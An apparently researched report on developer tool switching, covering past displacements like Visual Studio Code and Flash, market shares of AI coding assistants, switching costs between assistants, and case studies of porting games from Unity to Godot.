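### Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code is a free code editor from Microsoft, separate from the older and much larger Visual Studio. It reached version 1 in April 2016. In that year's survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, Visual Studio and Notepad++ led with about 35% each, followed by Sublime Text, Vim and Eclipse (Pit--Claudel, 2016, *Results of StackOverflow developer survey*). Visual Studio Code had 7%. Its share in the same survey rose to 35% in 2018, 51% in 2019 and 71% in 2021. *Top 10 Development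 Environments Used In 2019* (Choudhury, 2019) already listed it first, years before coding agents were useful.

Price only partly explains why developers moved to Visual Studio Code. It was free, and when version 1 came out, the research firm SlashData listed Visual Studio at $499 and Sublime Text at $70, but Eclipse was also free. Visual Studio Code started quickly, like a simple editor, but could also find errors and step through a running program, and anyone could add functions through extensions. Microsoft also published the Language Server Protocol, a standard that let one program supply code completion for a language in any editor that supported the standard. Supporting many languages therefore took much less work.

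Moving to Visual Studio Code took a programmer perhaps a few hours, since extensions reproduced the keyboard shortcuts of Vim and Sublime Text. Teams didn't have to move together, because colleagues can work on the same code in different editors. The tiny company behind Sublime Text could not improve its editor as quickly as Microsoft improved its own. GitHub's Atom, a free editor with a similar design to Visual Studio Code, came out earlier but was slower. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, and GitHub retired Atom in 2022.

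The survey figures overstate how many people left their old tools. RedMonk's *Stack Overflow Survey Results* points out that respondents could name every environment they used regularly. Visual Studio and Notepad++ still had about 30% each in 2019, so many people had added the new editor to the tools they already used. Eclipse did fall from about 23% to 14% over the same three years, but many of its Java programmers went to JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA.

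This was the fastest of the four displacements, and it happened where switching was easiest. Cursor and several other AI-centred editors are based on Visual Studio Code's open-source code, so switching to them is about as easy as it was in this case.

### Adobe Flash

Flash was both an authoring tool and a player that ran animations, video and games inside web browsers. Adobe estimated that the player was on about 99% of internet-connected desktop computers. For years it did things that browsers could not do themselves.

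The iPhone never ran Flash. In an open letter in April 2010, Steve Jobs cited battery life, security and poor touch support, and added that Apple didn't want another company's software between its platform and developers. Apple also had a commercial interest, because it sold apps through its own store and web games in Flash would have bypassed it. Bresnahan and Greenstein, in *Mobile Computing*, describe platforms as competing for the developers whose applications make them valuable, and Apple was protecting roughly that relationship with developers.

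The iPhone did not run Flash, so a publisher that wanted to reach iPhone users had to rebuild its Flash content as an app or with open web standards such as HTML5, which browsers could run without a plug-in. Video sites could do that fairly easily, but many small games were never rebuilt. Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers in November 2011. Google reported in 2017 that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020, ten years after Steve Jobs published an open letter explaining why Apple did not allow it on the iPhone.

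Adobe kept much of its Flash authoring business by adding HTML5 export to the Flash tool, which it renamed Animate, so artists could keep using a program they knew. Flash Player had a larger installed base, but this was worth little once Apple excluded it from the iPhone, the most valuable new device.

Apple's rules also threatened game engines. In April 2010 it banned iPhone apps written in languages other than a short approved list, mainly to stop Adobe from converting Flash programs into apps. Unity games used C#, which wasn't on the list. Apple relaxed the rule that September. If it had kept the rule, Unity could have lost most of its mobile business for a reason unrelated to the quality of its engine.

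### What the four cases have in common

| | What was new | Cost of moving | Incumbent's response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus 1-2-3 to Excel | A better spreadsheet, built for Windows | Macros, training, often a faster PC | Late Windows version, lawsuits | About 5 years |
| Borland to Microsoft | Visual programming for Windows, from its owner | Rewriting programs in another language | Delphi, four years after Visual Basic | More than 10 years |
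| Eclipse and other editors to Visual Studio Code | A fast, free, extensible editor | A few hours | Weak | About 3 years to reach half of those surveyed |
| Flash to open web standards | Phones that did not run Flash | Rebuilding the content | Left mobile, adapted the authoring tool | About 10 years |

Of these cases, only Visual Studio Code displaced its rivals mainly by being a better tool at a lower price, without help from a new device or operating system. Excel was also better than its rivals, but it won as users moved to Windows. Microsoft, which owned the underlying platform, copied the best feature of Borland, a smaller firm. Flash lost its users after Apple refused to allow it on the iPhone, so HTML5 didn't have to be better to replace it.

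The history offers little evidence that a better feature alone will draw most users away from an established platform when moving is expensive. The evidence is stronger that users move when something else forces them to rebuild anyway. Whether AI assistants matter for game engines therefore depends on which kind of change they are. An assistant in a side panel is a feature, and Unity has already opened its platform to outside agents. If developers stop working in the engine's editor altogether, the change looks more like what the shift to Windows did to Lotus, because the skills and habits that tie people to the editor lose their value.

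Under Bresnahan and Greenstein's pattern, a new platform might instead start with people who have never programmed and now make small games from a prompt. They have no existing projects to port, and professional studios might later adopt their tools if the tools improve enough. Unity's plan for Spark suggests that the company sees the same possibility. Incumbents don't always miss the new segment. Microsoft, for instance, led in operating systems both before and after the move to Windows.

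### Challengers that lost

The established product lost in all four cases, and people write far more about such losses than about challengers that failed. The cases can show how displacement happens, but they are almost no evidence of how often it does. The studies of mainframes and routers avoid this bias because they include every recorded purchase, whether or not the buyer switched. In most of the groups in those studies, the incumbent kept more than half of its customers. But the studies cover hardware from decades ago, and the buyers had no coding agents to help with conversion.

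Several of the forgotten challengers were spreadsheets. A magazine compared eighteen spreadsheets in 1982, and none of them was among the three that led the market ten years later. *PC Magazine*'s 1986 review judged that SuperCalc 4 could do everything Lotus 1-2-3 could and more, and that it would replace 1-2-3 if buyers were rational. It barely reduced Lotus's sales. In terms of the switching rule, SuperCalc 4 offered a real but small yearly gain, users still had to retrain if they moved, and Lotus could be expected to add the missing features. Nothing else was forcing users to change that year.

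Most reviewers rated Borland's Quattro above Lotus 1-2-3 from 1988 to 1995, and Borland sold it cheaply. When Excel 5 was new, Quattro's list price was $49, a tenth of what its competitors charged (zisman.ca, *Excel 5*). Lotus's lead over Quattro in units sold fell from about seven to one to two to one, but Quattro never overtook it. Liebowitz and Margolis think that once people decided switching was worth the trouble, they went straight to the best product, Excel. Microsoft could also supply all of them because extra copies of software cost almost nothing to make, whereas a factory with limited capacity would have left some customers for the runner-up. An AI-centred engine could therefore be better than Unity and still gain few users if another engine is better still.

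Lotus developed its own challenger to 1-2-3, called Improv, which failed. Improv introduced what became the pivot table, but Lotus released it in 1990 as a separate product for the NeXT, an expensive computer that few people bought. By the time Lotus added the idea to 1-2-3, its competitors had caught up. The reviewer of Excel 5 noted that Microsoft had waited and taken its rivals' best features, including Lotus's three-dimensional sheets and Quattro's tabs.

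Microsoft lost some contests for users even on its own operating system. Intuit's Quicken, a program for household accounts, kept its lead over Microsoft Money for years despite heavy promotion of Money, according to the Independent Institute. Microsoft stopped selling Money in 2009.

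## Have AI coding assistants already changed which developer tools people use?

Developers have been quick to change assistants but slow to change editors. Visual Studio Code took about three years to reach half of the respondents to Stack Overflow's survey. Claude Code came out in early 2025, and by mid-2026 about 39% of professional developers were using it at work, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). But Claude Code isn't an editor, so few of those developers had to give up their editor to use it.

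### Editor, assistant and model

Surveys often mix up the editor, the assistant and the model inside the assistant, which may come from a different company.

Cursor sells an editor and an assistant together and lets users choose among several companies' models. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and changes a project's files whichever editor is open. GitHub Copilot works inside Visual Studio Code, JetBrains' editors and the terminal, and also offers a choice of models. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of Microsoft's own engineers, disclose that they drafted the paper with Copilot, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus models. A survey would count them as users of a Microsoft assistant, even though the model they mostly used came from Anthropic.

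Stack Overflow's 2025 survey listed Claude Code as an editor, and it got 9.7%, compared with 17.9% for Cursor (Chan, 2026, *18 Most Used IDEs in 2026*). Someone who ran Claude Code in a Visual Studio Code panel could have selected both Claude Code and Visual Studio Code.

### Which assistants developers use

JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly and 68% used one every day. The table shows how many used each assistant at work, with an earlier figure where JetBrains gave one.

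| Assistant | Supplier | Earlier share | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 29% (mid-2025) | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | SpaceX, since August 2026 | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |
| JetBrains AI and Junie | JetBrains | | 9% |
| OpenCode | Open-source project | | 7% |
| Antigravity | Google | 6% (January 2026) | 6% |

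JetBrains sells editors and an AI assistant, so it has an interest in the results, though they do not show its assistant doing especially well. The January figures come from a separate survey of more than 10,000 developers with its own weighting (JetBrains, 2026), so a change of two or three points between the surveys may mean little. But Claude Code's share more than doubled, and Codex's grew fivefold. Claude Code was the most-used tool for 31% of developers.

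Copilot's share is much higher in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) than in JetBrains' data. The Stack Overflow survey lists Claude Code (66%) and Copilot (59%) as the most popular agents. These are probably shares of people who use agents, who make up about 66% of AI users. If so, roughly 44% of AI users use Claude Code and 39% use Copilot. The Claude Code estimate is close to JetBrains' figure, but the Copilot estimate is almost twice JetBrains' figure.

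Part of the gap may come from who answered. JetBrains asked professionals about their work and set quotas for each region, while Stack Overflow took answers from anyone who chose to respond. The Copilot name also covers line completion, chat and agents, so respondents may mean different things by it. Claude Code leads in both surveys, but Copilot's share could be anywhere from a fifth to two-fifths.

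Claude Code's lead appears bigger in public code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) traced 136.1 million commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (changes proposed for a project's owners to accept) on public GitHub to particular agents, and attributed 77% to Claude Code. This share overstates its lead because Claude Code adds its name to commits by default, and Amplifying counted Codex only by pull requests, which often contain several commits.

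Companies report different measures, so their figures are a poor way to rank the products. Microsoft said in January 2026 that Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* lists more than 5 million weekly users for Codex and more than $2.5 billion in revenue for Claude Code. Cursor's maker said in November 2025 that its annual sales had passed $1 billion.

Most of these numbers are probably out of date. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies take 70% of that spending and that one of them takes more than half of the total. The leader would earn over $17 billion a year from coding, and the runner-up less than $7 billion. The market for assistants is about as concentrated as the market for game engines, but its leaders changed within a year.

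### The editors kept their users

In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 75.9% of respondents used Visual Studio Code, 29% used Visual Studio and 27.1% used IntelliJ IDEA, JetBrains' Java editor. Visual Studio Code's share was 71% in 2021, so it grew even as Cursor appeared and reached 18%. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) noted that Cursor and Claude Code were attracting people who already used Visual Studio Code. Many people had evidently kept their old tool when they added a new one, as they did when Visual Studio Code was new.

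That survey took place in mid-2025, before most of Claude Code's growth. There is less evidence since then, but it points the same way. Second Talent (2026), a recruitment firm, reports that IntelliJ IDEA's share among Java developers rose from 71% to 84% in a year. JetBrains found that 39% of Copilot users ran it in a JetBrains editor, although its survey may over-represent its own customers even after weighting.

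User counts are also a weak measure of how much an editor matters. A developer who opens Visual Studio Code twice a day to read what an agent has written counts the same as one who types in it for eight hours. Microsoft gives Visual Studio Code away, so it loses little if people use it less. JetBrains charges for many of its editors, and a customer who mostly reads code might decide that a free one is enough.

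JetBrains has responded by supporting rival assistants in its editors. Claude's agent, Codex, Copilot and OpenCode run inside the chat panel, and developers can add dozens of others, including Cursor, through the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to editors. JetBrains also dropped Fleet, a lighter editor, and is previewing Air, in which developers run several companies' agents side by side. If its customers prefer Claude Code, JetBrains loses a sale of its own assistant but may keep the editor subscription.

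GitHub, the code host, has done better still. *Octoverse* (GitHub, 2026) reports record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits). Agents opened 110 million pull requests there in September 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*), which was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Much of that work came from Copilot's competitors, but it still went to a site that Microsoft owns. Assistants complement a code host, so Microsoft can gain from them even when its own assistant loses share.

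### Editors made from Visual Studio Code

The licence on Visual Studio Code's open-source code lets anyone change the editor and sell the result. Cursor and Windsurf reused its layout, keyboard shortcuts and extension system, so they could put their effort into the assistant.

Microsoft still controls the extension marketplace, and its terms allow only Microsoft's own products to use it, so other editors rely on Open VSX, a catalogue that the Eclipse Foundation runs. Extension makers have to publish there separately, and some don't.

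Microsoft kept several of its extensions proprietary, including its main tools for Python, C++ and C#, and licensed them only for its own editors. In April 2025 its C++ extension stopped working in Cursor, which had to find substitutes. Unreal games use C++ and Unity scripts use C#, so game developers who used Cursor were probably among the most affected.

These restrictions made Cursor less convenient, but it kept growing. Microsoft also responded by adding the same features. In November 2024, Cursor introduced an agent that edits several files and runs commands. Microsoft released a comparable agent mode to all Visual Studio Code users in April 2025 and published the code of its Copilot chat extension that June. Any editor maker can now study or reuse that code, so an agent panel alone no longer distinguishes an editor from its competitors.

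A five-month lead would have been too short to justify switching for the mid-game studio in the earlier example, but it was long enough for a programmer. If changing editors takes three hours and the new one saves an hour a day, the programmer recovers that time in three days, so the switch is worthwhile even if the old editor catches up later.

Leaving Cursor is just as easy, and its share fell from 18% to 12% in the first half of 2026. The sharpest fall was in China, from 28% to 16%, so part of the decline may have local causes. Claude Code and Codex grew most in those months, so many of the people who left probably went to them rather than back to Copilot. By the time Microsoft had matched the AI-centred editor, developers were moving to agents that didn't need their own editor.

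The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), a newsletter for software engineers, warned that many tools popular with early adopters never become mainstream because established vendors adapt first. This proved true for editors but not for assistants. Microsoft lost the lead in assistants to Anthropic within about a year, despite having the most popular editor, the largest code host and the first successful assistant.

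The makers of both copied editors ended up in larger companies. Google spent $2.4 billion on licence fees and compensation to hire Windsurf's chief executive in July 2025, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest. Cursor became part of SpaceX in August 2026. The editor's code was available for free, so buyers were presumably paying for the staff, the customers and the data that the assistant collects.

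### Microsoft's trial of Claude Code and Copilot CLI

The best evidence on how a large company takes up AI coding assistants comes from Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used logs of who opened which tool to study tens of thousands of its engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. Microsoft widely offered Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot, but bought Claude Code, which also runs in the terminal, only for certain divisions and individuals. Engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for years.

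Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied adoption only among software engineers with access to Copilot CLI but not Claude Code. For each week, they estimated how an engineer's odds of trying the tool for the first time depended on seniority, past work and colleagues. The strongest predictor was recent use among everyone under the same manager's manager. If more than a quarter of that group had used the tool in the previous two weeks, the engineer's odds were 216% higher than if nobody had. An engineer with a 5% chance of trying it that week when nobody in the group had used it would have had about a 14% chance when more than a quarter had.

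Engineers whose manager used the tool had 82% higher odds of trying it. Length of service made little difference, and the most junior engineers were slightly less likely to try it. The link with managers could reflect their influence, but it could also arise because similar people work in the same groups or because managers told their staff to use the tool.

Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on more than 60 days of the previous 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying the terminal version. But their odds of sticking with it, defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days, were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who had never used the editor version. They already had an adequate tool to go back to, as did the studio in the earlier example that stayed with the incumbent partway through making a game.

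The second part of the study measured output by merged pull requests, the changes that a team accepts into its code. It followed adopters, the engineers who used either tool in the first week of the trial. A statistical model used 15 months of earlier data and the record of engineers who used neither tool to predict how much the adopters would have merged without the tools. They merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% range from 14.5% to 33.7%. The same method found no effect when applied to a date three months earlier, when nothing had changed.

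The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study by Hao He and co-authors found that the gains in open-source projects that adopted Cursor had vanished by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the tools have improved since then, and that the earlier averages fell as less enthusiastic users joined.

Compared with their own weeks without the tools, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five days or more. Part of the difference may come from which tasks came up that week. Counting merged pull requests also favors people who split their work into small pieces, and it is weak evidence of whether the software got better.

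Engineers who used only Copilot CLI gained 24.9% in the weeks they used it, and those who used only Claude Code gained 11.4%. This surprised Murphy-Hill and colleagues, because public comparisons in early 2026 generally favoured Claude Code. They suggest that people used the two tools for different tasks, or that Microsoft had adapted Copilot CLI to how its engineers work. They disclose that they work for Microsoft and that it owns Copilot's maker. Only selected groups had Claude Code, and their work may have differed from everyone else's, so I would not treat the gap as a ranking of the two products.

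### The customer may not be the user

Shortly after 29 April, Microsoft announced internally that it would end Claude Code licences for most engineers in about a month, and told them to move to Copilot CLI. Microsoft was paying another company for a product that competed with its own, so it had reasons to do this whatever its engineers preferred. The change also affected only the assistant, and engineers could still use Claude because Copilot can run Anthropic's models.

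An employer can move thousands of developers at once by requiring them to switch. This includes developers who would never have got round to it themselves, and nobody has to wait for colleagues to go first. This is Farrell and Klemperer's coordinated switch, with the employer paying switching costs that existing users would refuse to pay in an open market.

Microsoft is an extreme case because few firms sell a rival to the tool they are cancelling. But large companies seem to choose differently from small ones. In the Pragmatic Engineer's 2026 survey, as summarised by COR Summit, 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code, while Copilot was more common at companies with more than 10,000 employees, where 56% used it. COR Summit attributes this to existing GitHub contracts and slow purchasing.

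GitHub is now relying on those contracts by putting Copilot inside GitHub Enterprise, the plan it sells to large organisations (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*). A company that already pays for that plan would need a reason to buy a second assistant. Companies that made both routers and switches had the same advantage in the 1990s.

A count of developers' favourite tools is a poor predictor of what large companies will buy. A vendor that wins over a purchasing department can also lose the account suddenly.

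### Are users locked in to their assistant?

Microsoft's one-month deadline suggests it expected leaving Claude Code to be fairly easy. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to find what a user would have to leave behind. It compared versions from July 2026 and, for eight of the scaffolds, also versions from about three months earlier.

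Much of what developers build up while using an assistant is plain text. Skills, for example, are written instructions that an assistant loads when a task needs them, and nine of the eleven systems read the same kind of skill file. Eight support the Model Context Protocol, which connects assistants to outside tools and data. A team that has written skills for its build process and connected its assistant to a database can therefore reuse most of that work with a competing assistant.

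Some suppliers have gone further and built tools that help customers switch to them. Codex can import a user's past sessions and settings from Claude Code, and it copied Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where a user's own scripts can run. OpenHands, an open-source agent, reads Claude Code's plug-in format. These are converters in Farrell and Simcoe's sense, and a challenger has more reason to build them than the market leader does. Codex's share grew fivefold in about half a year, but its importer may have contributed little, since awareness of Codex also rose from 27% to 65%.

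Other programs let people avoid choosing one assistant, because switching is almost as easy as changing a setting. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable engines under its own interface, and Databricks' Omnigent controls scaffolds from eleven suppliers through a single one.

Barbaste and colleagues nevertheless argue that scaffolds turned from tools into platforms in the first half of 2026. Plug-in marketplaces appeared, along with controls that let a company's administrators decide what an agent may do on every machine. Codex also keeps a memory across sessions, which gets more useful the longer someone uses it.

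Company-wide arrangements are the hardest to move. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the switching costs that protect American AI companies. They include conversation history, permissions, agents that companies have built into their automated testing, and the passwords and access rules for each Model Context Protocol connection. Companies also write prompts and tests to suit how one model behaves, and may have to rewrite them for another.

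| What the user has built up | What happens on leaving |
|---|---|
| Skill files | Most rival assistants can read them |
| Tool connections | The protocol is shared, but access rules and passwords need setting up again |
| Past sessions | Codex can import them from Claude Code |
| Plug-ins | Some rivals read the same format, and others need a new version |
| Permissions and company policy | Administrators redo them and may need a new security review |
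| Prompts and tests fitted to one model | The team checks them again and rewrites some |

Even the company-wide costs of switching assistants look small next to those of switching game engines. If a firm with 1,000 developers spent 400 hours on new permissions and security checks, and each developer lost two hours, the total at $60 an hour would be $144,000, or $144 per developer. Claude Code subscriptions run from $20 to $200 a month, so a rival that saved the firm $20 per developer each month would repay that cost in a little over seven months. The ten-person studio that was midway through a game faced $180,000, or $18,000 per person. The hours are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about a hundred to close the gap per person.

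Switching between models can be even easier. Taboga uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose makers do not release the trained model, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments suppliers bill for), against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Taboga's interpretation is that users pay the premium for reliability and integration, and to avoid migration costs.

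Migration costs are probably the smallest of the three, because OpenRouter exists to make changing models easy. Its customers more likely paid for the last 10% of performance, or because they trusted the supplier. Later figures support this. The closed models of the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% that July, though their volume almost tripled as the total grew. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

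OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are not typical of people who subscribe to Claude Code or Codex. Those subscribers buy the scaffold, the model and a usage allowance together, and a cheaper model from another company replaces only the model.

Market prices offer some indirect evidence about which suppliers are protected from competitors. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed close to the best American models and cost somewhat less to run. Over the next few days, shares in two other Chinese model makers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17%. Contracts tracking the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, both unlisted at the time, fell 1.8% and 5%. Taboga attributes the difference to the American companies selling whole systems to large numbers of existing customers, while the two Chinese firms competed mainly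 on the model. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because a wider fall in chip shares, company earnings reports and renewed fighting between the US and Iran happened over the same days.

Suppliers also keep a record of what millions of users asked for, accepted and corrected, which no import tool can transfer to a rival. Taboga notes that SpaceX's AI business now has this kind of data from Cursor, and Anthropic has it from its business customers. Customers lose nothing by leaving this data behind, so it isn't a switching cost. It could still be a moat if it makes the supplier's next model better than its rivals', unless competitors can get most of the benefit by training on that model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale.

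## What does it cost a studio to leave its engine or middleware?

The earlier example of a studio needing 3,000 hours to rebuild a half-finished game on another engine was illustrative. Real figures are scarce because few studios publish how much work a move took. The best records come from developers who tried moving games from Unity to Godot in late 2023, after Unity announced a fee for each installation of a game. Coding agents could not yet do much of this, so the records show roughly how much work a move takes by hand.

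### What a studio has to replace

The coin script in the maze game contains two kinds of code. Adding a point is ordinary C#, which Godot can also run, but detecting the ball's touch and removing the coin depend on Unity. A programmer who moves the game has to find Godot's version of each and then check that the coin still works. Some equivalents are close. Flores (2023), in *From Unity to Godot in a Weekend*, found direct counterparts for the Unity functions that run when an object appears and on every frame after that.

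Scenes are harder to carry over. The position of each wall, the size of its Collider and the coin's trigger setting exist only in Unity's files, which Godot can't open. Someone has to place the walls again or write a converter. ScriptableObjects, Unity files that can hold game data such as the price of a sword, cause the same problem. Models, textures and sounds mostly carry over because they come in common formats.

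Shaders are small programs that tell the graphics chip how to draw a surface, and each engine has its own dialect for writing them. Converting one can be as simple as renaming its data types, but a game may have more than a hundred shaders.

Plug-ins and bought assets are hard to move because the studio didn't write them. An inventory system from Unity's Asset Store calls Unity's code throughout, so the studio must find a replacement or port someone else's code. Losing even a small tool can be annoying. Mega Crit moved *Slay the Spire 2* to Godot, and co-founder Casey Yano named one regret, losing Unity's text-drawing tool TextMeshPro. *Mega Crit STS2 Reddit AMA* (2026), a summary of a question session with the developers on the fan site STS2 GG, reports his answer.

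Mega Crit also provides a rare measure of what it takes to learn a new engine. Before committing to Godot, eight of its staff, none of whom had released a Godot game, spent three weeks making a small one called *Dancing Duelists*, according to Ziva's *Slay the Spire 2 on Godot* (2026). Ziva sells an AI agent for Godot, so it has an interest in the engine's success. At 40 hours a week, the trial took 960 hours, or $57,600 at $60 an hour. The earlier example allowed only 300 hours of retraining for a studio starting a new game. With 960 hours, that studio would still move in every row of the table, but in the last row, where the rival is worth $60,000 over three years, it would gain only $2,400. (The trial also produced a finished game, so it was not purely a cost.)

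Supporting a console takes the console maker's permission as well as programming. *Paradox of Middleware* (Miric and Ozalp, 2020) explains that console makers give engine suppliers confidential technical information under licence, screen each product and its updates, and may charge fees. An open-source engine publishes all its code, so it can't include code that relies on this confidential information. Developers who use Godot therefore go through a third party such as W4 Games to make console versions. Godot Engine lists *Slay the Spire 2*, which was made with Godot, for Windows, Mac and Linux only. Ziva attributes the missing console versions to Godot, but the game's developers said only that they would finish early access first.

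Contracts usually matter less, since Unity sells seats by the year and FMOD sells a licence per game. The main exception is a publisher with many studios. MCV's *The Rise of Middleware 2.0* reports that in the PlayStation 3 era, Epic offered better royalty terms on deals that covered more games. A publisher that moved some studios to another engine could therefore have paid more for the rest.

These costs grow at different rates, and only some of them disappear when a studio starts a new game.

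| Part of the cost | What makes it grow | After the game is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Code that calls the engine | More features, unless a separate layer makes the calls | Mostly disappears, except for shared libraries |
| Scenes and settings | More levels and content | Disappears |
| Shaders | More custom graphics | Partly remains |
| Plug-ins and bought assets | Each purchase | Remains, because studios reuse them |
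| The studio's own editor tools | Years of use | Remains |
| Staff skills | Years of experience and the number of people | Remains |
| Console support | Each extra device | Returns with the next console release |
| Contracts | Deals that cover several games | Depends on the deal |

If a studio keeps updating a released game, its code and scenes stay costly to move for as long as the updates continue.

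### Five ports made by hand

The five best-known moves from Unity to Godot differ enormously in the time they took, partly because the developers were counting different things.

| Game | Size | What carried over | What the developers rebuilt or replaced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Oni Hunters* | More than 500 C# scripts, almost 3,000 assets | Game logic, maps, sprites | Three files of Unity calls, generated sound | A weekend |
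| *Caves of Qud* | About 500,000 lines in the game's core | Nearly all of the core | Enough of the Unity layer to start the game | About 16 hours, unfinished |
| *Sigil of Kings* | 75,000 lines of game scripts, plus shaders and tools | C++ plug-in, data files, most game logic | Drawing code, input, shaders, editor tools | Still under way after two weeks |
| *Road to Vostok* | A 3D shooter at the stage of its first public demo | No breakdown published | No breakdown published | 615 hours over three months |
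| *Slay the Spire 2* | More than two years of work in Unity | Most of the C# code | Text drawing, parts of the production process | No total published |

Brian Bucklew of Freehold Games, which makes *Caves of Qud*, posted his progress online as he worked on moving the game from Unity to Godot over a weekend. FullCleared's *Caves of Qud Developer Live Tweets ‘Porting’ Game to Godot* reported that the game started under Godot after about 16 logged hours, while GameFromScratch's *Developer Experiences Moving to Godot from Unity* put the figure at a little over 24. The result was a proof of concept, and Freehold did not expect to do a full port before the game's 1.0 release, due in 2024. Bucklew also wanted to show that Unity was no monopoly, which gave him a reason to choose the quickest possible demonstration.

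The most useful account is the day-by-day log of *Sigil of Kings* by its developer, who blogs as Byte Arcane. It starts with an inventory of about 94,000 lines that needed porting: 75,000 of game scripts, 12,500 of shaders and 6,500 of editor tools. Another 170,000 lines did not need porting because they were either a C++ plug-in or data in JSON, a plain-text format that any engine can read.

On the third day the developer copied all the game scripts into Godot, and the compiler reported 6,303 errors. Removing the references to Unity's libraries raised the count to 7,076. The developer then borrowed a technique from the *Caves of Qud* port, writing empty stand-ins for the missing Unity parts, such as GameObject and the function that prints a message. Many errors came from the same few missing names, so the count fell to zero after several hours. The game compiled but could not yet run, because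 the stand-ins did nothing.

The remaining work was to replace the stand-ins one by one. On the fourth day the developer sorted them by difficulty:

- **Easy:** logging, screen size, colours, random noise and saving user settings.
- **Medium:** keyboard and mouse input, sound, the developer's own menus, and calculations that Unity had spread across several processor cores.
- **Hard:** game objects, the camera, textures and materials, and the Unity function that drew thousands of map tiles at once.

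Even easy items caused trouble. While testing the noise function, the developer found that Godot was trying to compile a file deleted days earlier. Saving a table of test results into the project made Godot generate about 500 extra files, because it treats such tables as translations by default. Nobody can plan for such problems, though an experienced Godot user would probably have avoided them.

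Line counts are a poor guide to how long each part of a port takes. In *Unity to Godot part 2* (2023), Byte Arcane was still working through the easier items. *Unity to Godot part 3 overworld generation* (2023), published on 5 October, about two weeks into the port, covers rebuilding the tools that generate terrain tiles and mountain sprites. Players never see these tools, and they make up only 7% of the lines to be ported, but Byte Arcane had described them as very dependent on Unity.

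*Road to Vostok* is the clearest case of a complete port whose total hours were recorded. Its solo developer, Antti, moved the game in 615 hours over three months, according to 80 Level's *This Upcoming Survival Shooter Game Switches From Unity to Godot*. That is about 47 hours a week, so the port probably took up all of Antti's working time. At $60 an hour, the port cost $36,900, the price of one Unity Pro seat for sixteen years at the 2026 rate, so saving the seat fee could not have justified it.

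*Slay the Spire 2* is the largest commercial success among the five. PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire 2 is one of the year's biggest hits* reported that the game sold more than three million copies in its first week in March 2026. Mega Crit had already moved the game's content out of ScriptableObjects into ordinary C# classes, so most of the code "just worked" when the team copied it into Godot, as STS2 GG put it. In notes from the trial game, which Ziva quotes, Yano praised Godot's scene files for working well with version control and criticised its interface components. The studio now maintains its own modified copy of Godot, called MegaDot. It can fix problems in that copy without waiting for anyone else, but must keep it up to date with new versions of the engine.

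Ziva says this move took roughly 30 months of rebuilding. That figure seems to be just the time between Unity's announcement and the game's release. The team was also designing the game during those months, and its account of the code suggests that the port took a small part of that time.

### Separating the game from the engine

Size alone can't explain how hard a game is to move to another engine. *Oni Hunters* has more than 500 scripts and took a weekend to move. *No Escape?!*, a small endless-running game for phones, had to be rebuilt from scratch, according to its developer's post on the Godot forum, *From Unity to Godot*.

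Flores, who makes *Oni Hunters*, had been through difficult ports before and prepared for the next one by keeping all of the game's Unity calls in three files. The rest of the code used Flores's own commands, such as LoadMap, CreateActor and StartBattle, and only the code behind those commands had to change. The maps came from Tiled, a separate map editor, and the Unity scenes were mostly empty. The main difficulty was generated sound, which stayed silent in Godot until Flores built a custom version of the engine with a fix someone had proposed.

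As an illustration, suppose two studios each have a game with 500 scripts. In the first, 300 scripts call the engine directly and take two hours each to convert, for a total of 600 hours. In the second, all the engine calls are in three files that take ten hours each, for a total of 30 hours. Testing takes 12 minutes per script in both, which adds 100 hours, so the first studio needs 700 hours and the second 130. If both games double in size, the first studio's port grows to 1,400 hours and the second's to about 230, because the new scripts go through the same three files.

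If such a layer takes 150 hours to write and would save 570 hours in a port, it is worth writing when the chance of leaving the engine during the game's life is above 26%. The threshold is lower for a studio that reuses the layer in several games. Before September 2023, most studios probably thought their chance of leaving was far lower than 26%, so it was reasonable for them not to write one.

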